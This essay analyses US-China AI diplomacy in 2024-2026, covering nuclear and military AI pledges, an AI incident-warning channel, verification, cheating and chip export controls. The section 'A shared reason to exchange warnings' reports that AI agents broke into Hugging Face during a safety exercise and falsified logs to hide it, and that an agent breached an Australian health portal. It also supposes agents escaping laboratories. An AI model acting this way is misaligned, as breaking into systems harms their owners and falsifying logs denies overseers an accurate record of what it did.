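A government's actions are better evidence of its interests than opinion polls of its citizens, but those actions can be hard to interpret. A government may refuse to limit its AI because it distrusts its rival, because it expects to win the race, or because voters and companies at home oppose limits. Better verification might persuade a government that distrusts its rival, but not one that expects to win. If the opposition is domestic, the next election may matter more than better verification.

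Agreeing to a measure can reveal just as little about what a government wants. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to want mutual restraint or a race. A government that wants restraint would certainly accept a hotline, but so would nine in ten governments that want to race, because a hotline barely constrains them. Its acceptance should therefore raise the observer's estimate that it wants restraint only from 50 to 53 percent. If just one in five racing governments would accept a verified limit on training, accepting that limit would raise the estimate to 83 percent. The United States and China have so far agreed only to measures that barely constrain them.

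### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says the two also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the wording Lonergan quotes in War on the Rocks (2026) covers only the decision to use the weapons.

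The difference matters because AI can influence a decision without making it. An early-warning system might report an attack that isn't happening, or a planning system might be biased towards escalation. Lonergan points to research in which some language models, including China's DeepSeek, tended to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. A president with only a few minutes to judge such advice would still have control as the 2024 statement uses the term.

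Neither government gave up much, because each has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war and would probably keep people in charge of that decision even if the other didn't. The statement therefore doesn't show that either would accept a limit it disliked.

### A dialogue and a warning channel

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two governments would hold formal talks on AI. Both were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse it, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). They held the first session in September during trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Just before Xi Jinping's state visit,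 American officials led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed in New York that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of what the visit achieved. AI is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The item sets up a channel between the two governments for AI incidents and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November 2026. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

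The American list, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), contains the same two AI commitments but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to this name, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Since the two lists differ even on the name, the governments could easily disagree later about what counts as an incident, which neither list defines.

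### What followed in November

On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

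The day after Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. On 28 November, Udinmwen wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

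Bessent's wording also leaves room for disagreement. A drone that chose and attacked a single target on its own would break a promise to involve people in every military decision, but it might not break a promise to involve them in major actions. The United States has an interest in the looser reading, since its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

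It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a separate session of the dialogue or any result from one. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month, and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The leaders may have treated their own conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it.

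The two sides would have a precedent for sharing testing methods. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that safer Soviet weapons made Americans safer, and that the locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. A country that leads in AI might help its rival test models for the same selfish reason.

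Some AI safety work is harder to share. Bucknall and colleagues cite training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it safer but also more useful. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may involve secret information about such weapons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals start with research on verification and common protocols, where cooperation is less likely to help the other side's AI programme.

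### Measures that limit nothing

Lonergan classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid a war neither wants. They aren't arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI, change the balance between the two countries, or provide any means of verification or enforcement.

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. American leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviets from misjudging their intentions. The two countries added permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk in 1987 and extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016, President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election.

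The hotline carried that warning but gave Russia no new reason to heed it. Governments can also abandon such measures easily. Under the Vienna Document, European states, Russia and the United States share information about their armed forces, but Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop. Lonergan, in War on the Rocks, adds that negotiating these measures can become an end in itself. But she thinks that they are usually better than no communication, and that a state gives its rival an early warning when it suddenly breaks from an agreed routine.

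These measures last even between enemies because they require so little of either side. For the same reason, the two governments could run the channel perfectly for years without learning whether either would keep to a limit on AI training.

### A shared reason to exchange warnings

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, describes both as the kind of incident the new channel might cover.

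Neither victim was Chinese, but an agent that can break into an Australian government portal could also break into a Chinese one. China might mistake the intrusion for an American attack and retaliate. A warning from Washington could prevent that, which would serve both countries. So could a warning from Beijing if an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into American systems. False reports can also be dangerous. Lonergan mentions one that an AI system generated in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran, and that reportedly came close to starting a war between the United States and China.

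China confirmed the dialogue two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't be why the governments decided to talk. It may be part of the reason American officials concentrated on incident warnings in September.

A government won't always gain by reporting an incident. Suppose that being mistaken for an attacker would do it 10 units of harm, and admitting the accident would do it 1 unit through embarrassment and lost secrets. If it stays silent, there is a 30 percent chance that the other side traces the intrusion and treats it as deliberate, so the expected harm is 3. A warning reduces that chance to 5 percent, and the total expected harm falls to 1.5, including the harm from admitting the accident, so the government should report. But if the intrusion was so well hidden that the chance was only 10 percent, the expected harm from silence is 1, and staying silent is the better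 choice.

The channel should therefore work best for incidents the other country would notice anyway. It would work less well for a dangerous failure inside a laboratory, which outsiders might never discover. Yet such a failure could reveal more about whether anyone can control the next generation of systems.

A government might also describe a deliberate attack as an accident. The country receiving the message might find this hard to check, because a runaway agent could leave much the same traces as one following orders. If that country discovered the lie, it would be less likely to believe later warnings, including true ones.

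Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command systems. Triolo also warned that the channel would last only if both sides could protect the sensitive information they sent through it.

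### What Washington says it wants

Trump has refused to slow American AI development. At the Shenzhen summit, he rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, though he acknowledged that it has some bad elements that need careful handling, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. After the summit, he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety and had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He didn't want rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", and he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*.

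If Trump believes that the winner of the AI race wins everything and that America is well ahead, he may prefer a race to mutual restraint. That preference would make the game a deadlock. But he could say the same things if he wanted mutual restraint and thought China would never keep to it. Nobody has offered him a verified limit on both countries, so his refusals don't show which explanation is right.

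Bessent claims that dangerous Chinese models are behind AI cyberattacks, and that the best protection is for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. On this view, a lead makes America safer as well as more powerful. Yet he treats the pledge on military AI as having "nothing to do with competition".

American chip policy supports the view that Washington is trying to preserve its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips that they rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If the United States had wanted to offer China something in exchange for restraint, it might have expanded access to computing power rather than reducing it.

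Domestic politics may also explain both the talks and their limits. Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen says that a farm deal would be much easier to reach than one on AI or chips, and could help Trump in agricultural states. A president who wants quick results might postpone limits on AI even if he thought they would benefit the country.

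### What Beijing says it wants

China presents itself as a supporter of global rules. In July 2025, its premier released an action plan for governing AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. After the September 2026 summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang also said a fair relationship means not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". The Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, which quotes him, comes from a China Watch supplement, not the newspaper's own reporters.

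China also wants to lead in science and technology, and its latest five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of these fields. A country can compete to build the best AI and still want protection from accidents. A government that expected to write the rules could also gain power from them. In July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, and those countries might support it in a new organisation.

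As Lonergan notes, China's government considers AI a possible threat to the ruling party as well as to international security. It might therefore restrict some systems at home whatever the United States did. Americans couldn't take those restrictions as a sign that China would accept limits on military or frontier AI.

Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Some Americans think that China wants rules because it is behind. If both governments think this way, either may see an offer of talks from the other as a sign of weakness and decide to keep racing.

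Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results in September may be close to the most that current relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower in that position also has a strong reason to keep racing. The November pledge on military AI goes slightly further than the September agreement, but it has no agreed text or means of checking, so it doesn't disprove his view.

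### Would China cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants an agreement so that it can break it. They write that American courts and agencies enforce treaties at home, while Communist Party officials would make sure that Chinese companies ignored the rules. Because China is behind in AI models and chips, they argue, it would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up.

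Their evidence consists mostly of analogies to Germany after 1918, Soviet arms control and China's conduct under trade agreements, and they don't cite Chinese plans to violate an AI agreement. The German case also supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. By their own account, other countries knew about the German violations and lacked the will to respond, so better inspections alone would not have saved the Versailles Treaty.

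An unverified limit would constrain the United States more than China, because American employees, journalists and courts could expose a secret project, and China has fewer such checks. But inspection models assume that each state will cheat whenever it expects to gain, and even in these models monitoring can deter cheating.

A government that would cheat even if it expected to lose by cheating is a harder problem. In Gan's example, after paying for monitoring, Washington's expected payoff is 1.64 if both countries keep to a pause, but about −0.13 if it complies and China cheats. If Washington refuses to sign and both race, its payoff is 1.0. It should therefore sign only if it thinks China is at least 64 percent likely to comply. If it were certain China would cheat, no amount of monitoring would make the pause worthwhile, because even immediate detection would only return Washington to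 the race it would have had without signing.

If China would cheat whatever the consequences, as Dodge and Hochberg argue, even verified limits would fail. But they also write that China will join an agreement only if its leaders expect a comparative advantage, and a government that calculates this way can be deterred from cheating. China might still refuse to sign once it saw that the inspections would work, but its refusal would leave the United States no worse off than before.

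Whether expected cheating defeats an agreement also depends on what the other side stands to lose.

| Agreement | What Washington loses if China cheats | Does expected cheating defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Some warnings, and any secrets in its own reports | No, unless Washington treats silence as proof of safety |
| Pledge to keep people in control of weapons | Little, if it would keep people in control anyway | No, but the pledge provides little reassurance |
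| Unverified limit on training | Possibly the race | Yes |
| Verified limit on training | The time it takes to detect the breach and respond | Only if China can't be deterred or the response comes too late |

Dodge and Hochberg argue that nobody could verify a limit on AI, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email and an inspector would have nothing to count. They say computing time, models, engineers and electricity can't be inspected or capped. According to a footnote, the AI system Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

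Dodge and Hochberg propose that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing, including chips already in circulation. To do this, Washington would need to know who has the chips and who is renting them. Treaty inspectors could use much of the same information. Without it, China would be able to evade the export controls as well as a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg report examples of such suspected evasion. Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services.

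Export controls can tolerate more leaks than a treaty can, though. If smugglers get a tenth of the chips China wants, the controls have still kept out the rest. But if a state hid a tenth of its chips from treaty inspectors, it might have enough for a secret training run while the other side had stopped. Washington can also impose export controls without China's consent. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the technology will last five to ten years. After that, the United States would need either a lead that no longer depended on chips or an agreement with a stronger China.

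Some AI developers favour a similar policy even though they would like the race to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would prefer a slower pace. Amodei said his company couldn't slow down because rival countries were building the same technology about as fast, and an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China so that American companies could settle the pace among themselves.

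Amodei's proposal would let American companies slow down without China doing the same, provided their lead over China lasted as long as the slowdown. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the American chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

### Declarations by other states

Most other governments have taken a position on AI only by signing international declarations. None of those in the table is binding.

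| Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, on AI safety, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, on AI safety, May 2024 | Signed | Didn't sign |
| Seoul, on military AI, September 2024 | Signed | Didn't sign |
| Paris, on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | Didn't sign | Signed |
| A Coruña, on military AI, February 2026 | Didn't sign | Didn't sign |

The American record on AI agreements changed between September 2024 and February 2025, when the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The country's position in the race with China hardly moved in those five months, but Trump replaced Biden as president. This suggests that the refusal had more to do with the new government's views than with any change in strategic interests. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain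 also declined to sign, saying that the declaration didn't deal adequately with global governance or national security.

In December 2024, 166 states voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The United States voted against a similar resolution the following year. Countries that don't expect to build the most advanced weapons give up little by supporting limits on them, so a large majority is weak evidence that the leading military powers would comply.

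Even some governments with much less at stake in the race are cautious about agreements on military AI. At the A Coruña summit, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration on its use. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the choice governments faced as a prisoner's dilemma, which a voluntary declaration couldn't have resolved.
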